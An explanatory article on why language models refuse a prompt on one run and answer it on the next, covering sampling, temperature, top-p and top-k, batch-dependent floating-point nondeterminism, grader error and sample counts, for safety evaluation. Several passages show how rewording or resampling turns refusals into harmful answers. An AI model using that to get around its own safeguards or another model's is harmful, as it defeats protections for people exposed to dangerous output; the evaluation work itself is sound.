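# Random variation in language-model refusals: sampling, inference nondeterminism and the number of samples needed

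## Why the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time

Developers train most large language models to refuse certain prompts, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. Researchers test this by sending a model a list of prompts and counting the refusals, commonly using a single response to each prompt. That count depends partly on chance, because a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times to each of four openly available models. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

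### How a model produces a response

A model produces its response one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so every token gets a positive probability and the probabilities add up to one. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This process repeats until the response ends.

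*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, uses an example vocabulary of four tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The software lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. A number below 0.637 gives the first token, and a number between 0.637 and 0.839 gives the second. Every later token depends on the one just drawn, so two runs that differ at one token can go on to produce very different text.

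Whether a model refuses often seems to depend largely on the first token it samples. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) collected about 36,700 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The token "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals and only 1.7% of the other responses. The true link may be somewhat weaker, because they identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and could have misclassified refusals worded differently.

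The opening words of a response do not completely determine whether the model refuses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals of harmful prompts by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, began "I'm sorry, but I" when the software always took the top-scoring token. With very random sampling, 43% of responses to the prompts the model had refused departed from that opening within four tokens. Most of these were still refusals, since about 93% of the samples in the main runs at that level of randomness declined in some wording. A few responses started as if to comply and declined later.

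Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they reply, which gives two runs of the same prompt more chances to diverge before the reply begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines prompts for which whether the model refused varied widely from one chain to another but hardly at all once the chain was fixed. For these prompts, the random draws that decide the outcome occur during the reasoning. The prompts were selected for this property, so the study shows that they exist but not how common they are.

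### The settings that shape a run

Several settings affect which token comes next. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before sampling, and a lower temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Division by zero is undefined, so "temperature zero" in practice means greedy decoding. When tokens are drawn at random, a seed sets the starting state of the random number generator. The generator is deterministic, so the same seed produces the same series of random numbers.

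Other conditions are hidden from the user. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) points out that one user's request may share a batch with strangers' requests. A model's serving stack is the hardware, numerical precision, software and batching rules used to run it. Two companies that offer the same model may well use different serving stacks.

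### What counts as a refusal

Somebody or something has to label each response, and this is the grader: a person, a rule that searches for set phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. Larsen's graders, both language models, used three labels. A refusal declines the request or redirects the user on grounds of safety. A partial answer gives limited information with caveats or warnings. An answer simply does what the prompt asks. (Larsen calls the last of these compliance.)

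The measured instability depends heavily on how partial answers, the middle label, are counted. A flip is a difference in label between two responses to the same prompt, and the flip rate is the share of prompts with at least one flip among k samples (complete responses). Larsen found an average flip rate of 24.9% over the four models, with k = 20 and all three labels. The rate fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as answers and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Counting them as refusals therefore removed more than half of the apparent instability without changing any response. Anyone reporting a yes-or-no refusal rate needs to state how partial answers were counted.

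### The refusal probability of a prompt

The refusal probability p of a prompt is the chance that a given model refuses it under fixed settings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the corresponding quantity for harm, and their definition carries over directly:

p = P[ g(x) = refusal ]

Here x is a response drawn at random from the model for the prompt, g is the grader, and p is the probability that g marks x as a refusal. Each response is like one toss of a biased coin, so a single refusal shows little more than that p is above zero.

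In principle, p can be calculated without sampling. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and p is the sum of these products over every possible response that counts as a refusal. There are too many such responses to list. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of typical refusal openings. This takes little compute, but it misses refusals that open with unlisted words and counts a helpful correction as a refusal if it opens with "It is not accurate", which is on the list. Sampling full responses and grading them avoids both errors but requires many more runs.

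Refusal probability depends on the prompt, the model and the settings together, so changing the temperature can change it. Larsen's 20 runs per prompt, for example, used five seeds at each of four temperatures. They therefore mix draws from up to four refusal probabilities, and some of the flips may reflect the change in temperature as well as chance.

### Three sources of variation

Two responses to one prompt can get different labels because of the random draws, small numerical differences in the computation, or an error by the grader. The invented prompt "How do I open my neighbour's shed without the key?" can illustrate all three causes. Suppose the candidates for the first token are "I", "To", "The" and "You", with the same four logits as in the toy vocabulary above. A response that starts with "I" declines to help with getting into someone else's property, and one that starts with "To"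 explains how to open a padlock.

With ordinary sampling, a random number of 0.41 selects "I" as the first token, and the user gets a refusal. On the next run, with the same model and prompt, the number is 0.70, the first token is "To", and the user gets instructions.

A fixed seed would repeat the random number 0.41, but outputs can differ even when the prompt, model, settings and seed are all the same. This is known as inference nondeterminism. A server that processes the request in a different batch may round intermediate results differently and produce slightly different logits. If the random number is very close to the boundary of 0.637, a tiny shift in that boundary can change the chosen token from "I" to "To". Greedy decoding uses no random number, but its output can also change when two tokens are nearly tied. If "I" scored 2.501 and "To" scored 2.500, a change in the third decimal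 could reverse their order and turn the refusal into an answer.

The grader can produce a flip even when the model's reply doesn't change. For example, the reply might be "I'd leave the lock alone, but a locksmith could open it in minutes if your neighbour agrees." A rule that searches for "I can't" would label this an answer. A language model used as the grader might call it a refusal, then call it a partial answer when it grades the same words again. Larsen tested for this using prompts whose five greedy responses were byte-identical. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so its own random sampling probably accounts for some of the inconsistency. Because the rate differed between the two models, a grader's error measured in one setting should not be assumed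 to hold in others.

In practice, these sources of variation occur together. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared greedy responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, leaving numerical differences and grader error. Automated scoring flagged 63 possible flips. A human reviewer judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour and the other 46 to be scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer had failed to recognise. With only one reviewer, the exact split is uncertain, but the results are evidence that the serving stack can change a refusal. They also suggest that an unchecked grader can make the effect look several times larger than it is.

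Grader error also distorts the estimate of p. If a model refuses a prompt every time and the grader mislabels 2% of refusals at random, the measured refusal probability will approach 0.98 as the number of samples grows, because more samples reduce sampling error but not the grader's systematic error.

### Two prompts that look alike

If a model refuses one prompt with probability p = 0.99 and another with p = 0.6, a test that samples one response to each will record two refusals 59% of the time (0.99 × 0.6). In those cases, the results show no difference between the prompts.

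A rerun brings the difference out. Two independent samples of one prompt disagree if the first is a refusal and the second is not, which has probability p(1 − p), or if it happens the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of either is the rerun disagreement:

rerun disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

This probability is about 2% for the prompt with p = 0.99 and 48% for the prompt with p = 0.6. The maximum is 50%, at p = 0.5, so the second prompt's outcome is almost as unpredictable as possible, even though the model refuses it more often than not. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, which is reasonable for separate random draws at a fixed temperature. The formula is a poor guide to greedy decoding, where two runs in identical batches may repeat the same computation.

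Rerun disagreement always compares two samples, whereas the flip rate rises with the number of samples, k. At p = 0.99, the chance of at least one flip is about 5% among five samples and about 18% among twenty. Two studies of the same model could therefore correctly report very different flip rates if they used different values of k, so a flip rate can't be interpreted without its k.

The average refusal rate over a list of prompts does not measure how consistently a model refuses each one. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time on average. If it always refuses four-fifths of the prompts and never refuses the rest, a rerun will reproduce every label. If it instead refuses each prompt with probability 0.8, about 32% of the labels will differ between two runs, even though the average will be close to 80% both times.

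### Changes that are not random

All of this variation occurs with p held fixed. Other changes move p itself, and more samples will not average them away.

Rewording a prompt can change whether a model refuses it. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful prompts 25 times, without using tricks, and estimated the probability of a harmful response to every version. For one prompt, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45% when the question asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". That was the worst of the 25 rewrites, so it shows the largest effect rather than the typical one. Instructions about the form of the reply can also affect refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of persona prompts (which tell a model to respond as a particular kind of person), models tended to refuse more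 when the prompt did not force them to answer. The effect was strong on a task about offensiveness and almost absent on a task about logical inference.

Context that an application adds automatically is harder to notice. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the text reaching the model may include retrieved documents, stored memories of earlier conversations and a list of available tools. A user who types the same words twice may therefore have sent two different prompts. The provider may also have updated the model between the two attempts, in which case the old p describes only the earlier version.

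A pair of responses is not enough to distinguish the effect of these changes from chance. If p is 0.6, someone who asks the shed question, then adds a user profile and asks again, has a 48% chance of seeing the label change even when the profile has no effect.

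## Choosing the temperature at which to measure refusals

Temperature changes the probability of every candidate token, so a model that refuses a prompt on some runs at one temperature may refuse it on all runs or none at another.

### How temperature changes the refusal probability

The software divides each logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

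Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula is ordinary softmax. In the shed example, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the refusing opening "I" has a probability of 87% at T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 2.

The effect on refusals is easier to see with only two possible openings. Suppose one opening has logit r and always leads to a refusal, and the other has logit a and always leads to an answer. The refusal probability is then

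p = exp(r/T) / (exp(r/T) + exp(a/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r/T), and writing g for the logit gap r − a, gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Only the ratio g/T matters, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. The table below gives p for one prompt with g = 1 and another with g = −1. Its last two columns describe a list with equal numbers of each kind of prompt.

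| Temperature | p when g = 1 | p when g = −1 | Average refusal rate of the list | Rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 50% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 50% | 7% |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature pushes each prompt's refusal rate towards 0% or 100%. The overall refusal rate can rise or fall, depending on the mix of prompts. If 80% of the prompts have g = 1 and the rest have g = −1, the overall rate rises from 64% at T = 1 to 80% under greedy decoding. If the proportions are reversed, it falls from 36% to 20%.

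### When greedy decoding gives the less common outcome

When a model has more than two possible openings, the top-scoring token may not lead to the more common outcome. Suppose a model opens with "I can't" with probability 0.30, "Sorry" with probability 0.25 and "Here" with probability 0.45, treating each opening as a single token. The first two lead to refusals, so the model refuses 55% of the time at T = 1, even though "Here" is the top-scoring token.

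Dividing logits by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Setting T = 0.5 squares the three probabilities, which gives 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.2025 before rescaling, and lowers the refusal rate to 43%. Greedy decoding always picks "Here", so a greedy test would never record a refusal, even though the model refuses this prompt more than half the time at T = 1.

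The opposite error may be more common. In the Llama 3.1 8B responses that Epifantsev and colleagues collected, almost every refusal began with "I", while answers can begin in many ways. If "I" has a probability of 0.40 and four openings that lead to answers have 0.15 each, the model refuses 40% of the time at T = 1, 64% at T = 0.5 and always under greedy decoding. If borderline prompts often have this pattern, tests that use greedy decoding will overstate how reliably a model refuses them.

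### How far the opening determines the outcome

These examples assume that the first token decides whether the model refuses, which is a fair approximation for models that reply without reasoning first. For each of seven models, Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and measured how well it predicted refusals under greedy decoding. Given one prompt that led to a refusal and one that did not, the classifier scored the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Because the classifier predicted only the greedy outcome, its accuracy does not show that p is close to zero or one at higher temperatures.

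Stock phrases are a less reliable guide. Howard and colleagues compared the start of each greedy response with a list of known refusal openings. At least 2.5% of refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and about 20% of those by Qwen2.5-7B did not match the list. Across all seven models, only 4.3% of these missed refusals started as if to comply and declined later. Most deflected the request, pushed back on it or used refusal wording not on the list. An estimate of the logit gap based on a few stock phrases would therefore leave out some of the ways a refusal can begin.

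In reasoning models, the first token of a response poorly predicts whether the model will refuse, but it can still affect the outcome. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The vast majority of their responses to harmful prompts began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. The researchers then forced responses to start with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety". On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, this reduced the share of unsafe responses from 49% to 20% for the 7B model and from 37% to 4% for the 8B model. An eight-token opening about safety reduced the shares slightly less, to 25% and 11%.

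Forcing a token shows that the opening can change what follows, but these models rarely start with "Safety" by themselves, so we can't infer how often ordinary sampling would have the same effect.

### What top-p and top-k cut off

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the random draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The letters in these names are unrelated to the number of samples k and the refusal probability p.

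Top-p and top-k can each change the refusal probability. In the example with "Here" at 0.45, "I can't" at 0.30 and "Sorry" at 0.25, a top-p threshold of 0.7 drops "Sorry", which lowers the refusal rate from 55% to 40% although the temperature is still 1. A top-k of 2 has the same effect.

Cutting off low-probability tokens can also remove a rare outcome from a test. If a refusing opening has a probability of 0.96 and an answering opening has 0.04, a top-p threshold of 0.95 removes the answering opening, so it would never appear however many samples were taken at those settings. If the software applies temperature before top-p, raising T to 2 changes the probabilities to 0.83 and 0.17. Top-p then keeps both openings, and the refusal probability p drops from 1 to 0.83.

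Default top-p and top-k values differ between models. Howard and colleagues list a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64 for three models in Google's Gemma 4 family. Two tests at temperature 1 can therefore sample from quite different sets of tokens.

### How flips change with temperature

Larsen measured the effect of temperature on flips directly, using four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. The prompts did not include the text that attackers add to defeat safety training. Larsen used no system prompt and switched off top-p and top-k.

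The overall flip rates of 18% to 28% cover all four temperatures. The table below gives the share of prompts with at least one flip among the five seeds at each temperature, using all three labels.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
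| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The flips at T = 0 come from inference nondeterminism and grader error, so the rise from 7.8% to 19.4% measures the effect of temperature better than the 19.4% alone. Some of the rise may also come from the grader, because more varied wording creates more chances for inconsistent grading.

The effect differed considerably between models. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate more than quadrupled between T = 0 and T = 1. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate had made most of its increase by T = 0.3, and higher temperatures made almost no difference. Qwen 3 8B can reason before it replies, but Larsen does not state whether it did. If it did, the limit of 512 tokens per response could have cut off some of its reasoning before it reached a reply.

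Most prompts were stable at every temperature. On average, a prompt's most common label accounted for 97.7% of its five responses at T = 0 and 94.2% at T = 1. A minority of borderline prompts therefore produced most of the flips.

Many of those borderline prompts asked for copyrighted text. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label, and sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that the models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The grader's labels may also have been inconsistent, since a reply that summarises a song and quotes one line could reasonably get any of the three labels.

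The exact category figures need caution. Together with the 20% of 30 misinformation prompts that were unstable, they imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125 (14.3% of 876). Overlapping categories could explain the discrepancy. The ranking probably still holds because the gap between copyright and the other categories is so large, and a list with many copyright prompts is likely to look less stable than one without them.

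Larsen reports lower flip rates with two labels than with three, but gives this comparison only for all 20 runs together. Some of the rise in flip rate with temperature may therefore come from responses changing between full refusals and partial answers.

Howard and colleagues found a much lower rate for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the same models. They took prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at higher temperatures. At T = 1, only 3.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Larsen found flips for 23.6% of prompts with the same model and temperature, even with half as many samples per prompt.

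Differences in method could account for this gap. Howard and colleagues used two labels instead of three and started only from prompts that the model had refused. They also used a sampling rule that cuts off unlikely tokens, while Larsen allowed every token. The prompts differed too, and neither paper shows how much each difference contributed. A flip rate from one study is a poor predictor of the rate in another, even when the model and temperature match.

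Across the seven models that Howard and colleagues tested, 3% to 17% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding had at least one non-refusal at T = 1, and about 15% to 38% did at T = 2. Because all these prompts were refused under greedy decoding, any changes could only be from refusal to non-refusal. The results do not show whether higher temperatures also turned greedy answers into refusals, so the change in the overall refusal rate is unknown.

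### How failure rates change with temperature

More flips do not necessarily mean more failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) estimated how often models fail when given the same prompt many times. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), is named after the reliability engineering practice of stressing components so that faults appear sooner.

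The main experiment used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, with 100 samples per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. Broadwater's other write-up of the method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports about 225 prompts. The smaller number fits the 18 categories and the 9,000 responses per model that the first paper reports at T = 0.

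The failure rate stayed roughly flat for three of the models, but for GPT-OSS-20B it fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8.

That fall is not good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B refuses more at higher temperatures. Broadwater counted a response as a failure if it was harmful, did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, or was gibberish. At T = 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses were gibberish, and only 1.7% were harmful or lacked a refusal. A fall of about five percentage points must therefore be due mostly to less gibberish. The paper gives this breakdown only for T = 0, so the change in refusals is unknown.

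The choice of prompts made more difference than the temperature. In a separate calibration run with Gemma 3N E4B, Broadwater found that the failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 7.6% at T = 1. On the main set of prompts, the same model failed 19.5% of the time at T = 0. Most of those failures were replies that did not explicitly refuse, which the grader had to count as failures even if they contained nothing dangerous.

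The flip rate can rise while the failure rate stays flat, because an average does not measure how consistent the responses to each prompt are. In the list of prompts with g = 1 and g = −1, the average refusal rate is 50% at every temperature, because new answers to one half of the prompts cancel out new refusals of the other half as the temperature rises. However, the chance that two samples of a prompt disagree rises from 0% under greedy decoding to 39% at T = 1.

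Larsen found a similar divergence. At T = 1, the mean flip rate was at its highest, but the share of responses that fully answered the harmful request was at its lowest, 3.0%. Larsen warns that the low share may reflect less coherent text rather than safer behaviour. The grading scheme had no label for incoherent responses, so the grader had to fit them into one of its three labels.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times at three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of questions with consistent answers fell from 79% at T = 0.3 to 50% at T = 1, while average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%.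 The study shows with real models that individual answers can become far less stable while average accuracy changes little, though it did not test refusals.

The larger models in that study were more consistent. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of questions at T = 0.3 and 94% at T = 1. This pattern may not hold for refusals. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model that Howard and colleagues tested, gave at least one non-refusal at T = 1 for 14% of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, a higher share than for four of the six smaller models.

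The average failure rate indicates how many bad responses to expect when users send each prompt once. The consistency of responses to each prompt indicates how far to trust a single-sample test and how much a user could gain by trying again. For a prompt with g = 1, sending it five times at T = 1 gives a 79% chance of at least one answer, compared with no chance under greedy decoding.

### Models that reason before they reply

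Temperature normally affects every token in a chain of reasoning as well as the opening of the reply, so the two-opening formula doesn't give a reasoning model's refusal probability. A higher temperature may change the assessment of the request in the reasoning, several hundred tokens before the reply begins.

There is little evidence on how large this effect is. Howard and colleagues switched off reasoning in the five models that offered it, and Larsen does not say whether it was on for Qwen 3 8B. The model whose failure rate fell in Broadwater's test, GPT-OSS-20B, was designed by OpenAI to reason before replying, but gibberish accounts for most of the fall. Results from models that reply directly may not hold for reasoning models, which need to be tested separately.

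Evaluators may not be able to choose the temperature of a commercial reasoning model. Support for setting a temperature or a seed can depend on the model and the reasoning mode, so evaluators need to check the current documentation for the exact model. Omitting the temperature from a request does not set it to zero, which is why the grader Larsen used ran at 1.0. If the provider fixes the temperature, evaluators can still measure p at that setting by sampling repeatedly.

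### Which temperature to use

An evaluator who wants to know how often users will meet a refusal should measure at the temperature users get, with the same top-p and top-k, because any other choice gives the refusal probability of a different system. If users can set the temperature, it makes sense to test the default and the highest value they are likely to choose. The results should stay separate, because a pooled average depends on how many samples the evaluator took at each temperature.

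Greedy decoding is useful when repeatability matters more, such as when an engineer is tracing the cause of a particular refusal or checking whether a software update changed any responses. It also needs fewer runs, because most prompts get the same label each time. However, Larsen found that some labels flipped even at T = 0, so a single run is not fully repeatable.

Greedy decoding can hide a large change in p or exaggerate a small one. Suppose a user profile reduces the logit gap of a prompt from 1 to 0.2. At T = 1, the refusal probability falls from 0.73 to 0.55, but greedy decoding gives a refusal both times. If the profile instead moves the gap from 0.1 to −0.1, the probability at T = 1 hardly changes, from 0.52 to 0.48, but under greedy decoding the model goes from always refusing the prompt to always answering it.

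A low temperature such as 0.3 still exaggerates small changes around g = 0 and still requires repeated samples. It is the right choice mainly when the product runs at that temperature.

Tests at high temperatures also need a separate label for incoherent text. When Llama 3.1 8B ran with its default top-p of 0.9, the automatic detector used by Howard and colleagues flagged 70.5% of its responses as incoherent at T = 1.5 and nearly all of them at T = 2. Such responses would overstate the model's safety if counted as refusals and understate it if counted as answers.

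## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same response

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a model that computes the same logits twice will produce the same text. But the logits often differ slightly between runs, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounding depends on how the server organises its work.

### How the order of addition changes a sum

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so results often have to be rounded. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, illustrates this rounding with a format that keeps three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this format stores it as 1250.

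A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. Grouping the same numbers as 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

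A language model computes its logits through many long sums, so changing the order of addition anywhere in the model can shift the logits slightly.

### How other requests change the order

A server groups requests into batches because its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run the model, work more efficiently on many requests at once. The size of a batch rises and falls with the number of requests waiting.

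GPUs do arithmetic with routines called kernels, and in many kernels the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. With a large batch, a kernel can assign each sum to a single GPU core, which adds all the terms. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add up the partial results. For example, it might split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20. Splitting the sum is faster in this case, but it changes the points at which rounding occurs.

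*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the differences come from how the server adds up a request's own numbers, and that other requests matter only because they change the shape of the computation. What other users wrote has no direct effect on the request's logits. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets bit-identical results whatever else is in its batch, and many standard kernels are not.

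### Evidence that batching is the main cause

A common explanation is the timing of parallel threads. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each one added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, small differences in timing would change the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to thread scheduling, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) lists thread scheduling among the causes.

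In "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", Horace He argues that thread timing plays no part in ordinary inference, because the kernels that run a trained model almost never add results in the order that threads finish. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-identical results every time. However, the result for one row changed when he multiplied that row alone instead of as part of a 2,048-row matrix. The computation is therefore repeatable for a fixed batch, but users can't see or control which other requests are in the batch with theirs.

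He also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. These kernels also use parallel threads, so thread timing probably did not cause the differences.

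That test used one prompt and one model, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found the same pattern in several small models. The study ran each text alone twice and then in a batch. The top-scoring token was always the same in the two solo runs but sometimes changed in the batch.

### How a small shift changes the chosen token

The size of the shifts depends on the number format. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that has less precision so that it can cover a very wide range of values. FP16 also uses 16 bits but is more precise, and FP32 uses 32 bits. A format with m bits for its digits has 2ᵐ evenly spaced values between 8 and 16, so neighbouring values near a logit of 12 are 8/2ᵐ apart.

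The last column of the table comes from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who compared the top-scoring token of Qwen2.5-0.5B at 32,640 positions when a text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32.

| Format | Bits for digits (m) | Gap between neighbouring values around 12 | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | about 0.000001 | 0 |

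Suppose the token "I", which leads to a refusal, has an exact logit of 12.04, and "To", which leads to an answer, has 12.02. BF16 can store 12 and 12.0625 but nothing in between, so 12.04 rounds up to 12.0625, 12.02 rounds down to 12, and greedy decoding picks "I". In another batch, rounding errors earlier in the model might change the logit of "I" to 12.03 and that of "To" to 12.04. These round to 12 and 12.0625, so greedy decoding picks "To" and the model answers.

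In FP16 the earlier errors would be about eight times smaller. The two values would still round to about 12.04 and 12.02, and the model would refuse both times.

Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie of this kind. In one BF16 run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a logit gap of about 0.125. In a run with a different configuration, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

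A token can change only if the shift is larger than the gap between the top two logits. In an FP16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 token changes occurred where that gap was below 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of positions. With BF16, tokens can change at wider gaps. In one of their BF16 tests, half of the changes occurred at gaps of 0.125 or less, and the widest gap at which a token changed was 0.5.

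Changes are rare at any one position, but a long response has many positions. The BF16 figure in the table is about 1% per position. If each position had that risk independently, about 63% of 100-token responses would change in at least one position.

Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again under normal batching. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, but after that most pairs had almost no consecutive matching tokens.

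### When a near-tie can change a refusal

Most of these differences don't affect whether the model refuses. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" lead to much the same biography, and a tie between "I can't" and "I'm sorry" leads to a refusal either way. A tie can change whether the model refuses only if one token leads to a refusal and the other to an answer.

In the shed example, the logits of "I" and "To" differ by 1.15, much more than the shifts measured in BF16, so greedy decoding would refuse every time, even though the refusal probability at T = 1 is only 64%. With just two possible openings, a logit gap below 0.125 means a refusal probability between 47% and 53% at T = 1. Few prompts are likely to be that evenly balanced, so a prompt that is quite unpredictable under ordinary sampling can still be completely stable under greedy decoding.

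A near-tie later in the reply, or anywhere in a reasoning model's chain of reasoning, can also change the outcome.

### The effect at higher temperatures

A shift that reverses a greedy refusal has little effect on the refusal probability p at T = 1. In the two-opening formula, a small shift δ in the logit gap changes p by approximately

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × δ/T

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured BF16 shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.084. At T = 1, a shift of that size changes p by about two percentage points if p is 0.5, and by less than 0.1 points if p is 0.99. At T = 0.1, it would change p by about 20 points if p is 0.5.

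Fu and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They ran prompts 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 on four models and four kinds of chip. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, so the difference comes from softmax. The variation was similar in size for all four models and for versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. A model's sensitivity therefore seems to depend mainly on how often it gives tokens intermediate probabilities and on how long its responses are.

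Inference nondeterminism is a minor problem for an evaluator who samples at T = 1. Two samples of a prompt with refusal probability p = 0.5 already disagree half the time because of the random draws, and that rate barely changes if nondeterminism shifts p to 0.52.

### How much outputs differ between systems

Yuan and colleagues measured how much temperature-zero outputs depend on hardware and batch size. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, more than 90% of responses to a set of maths problems were not identical across configurations in 16-bit precision (BF16), compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision (FP32).

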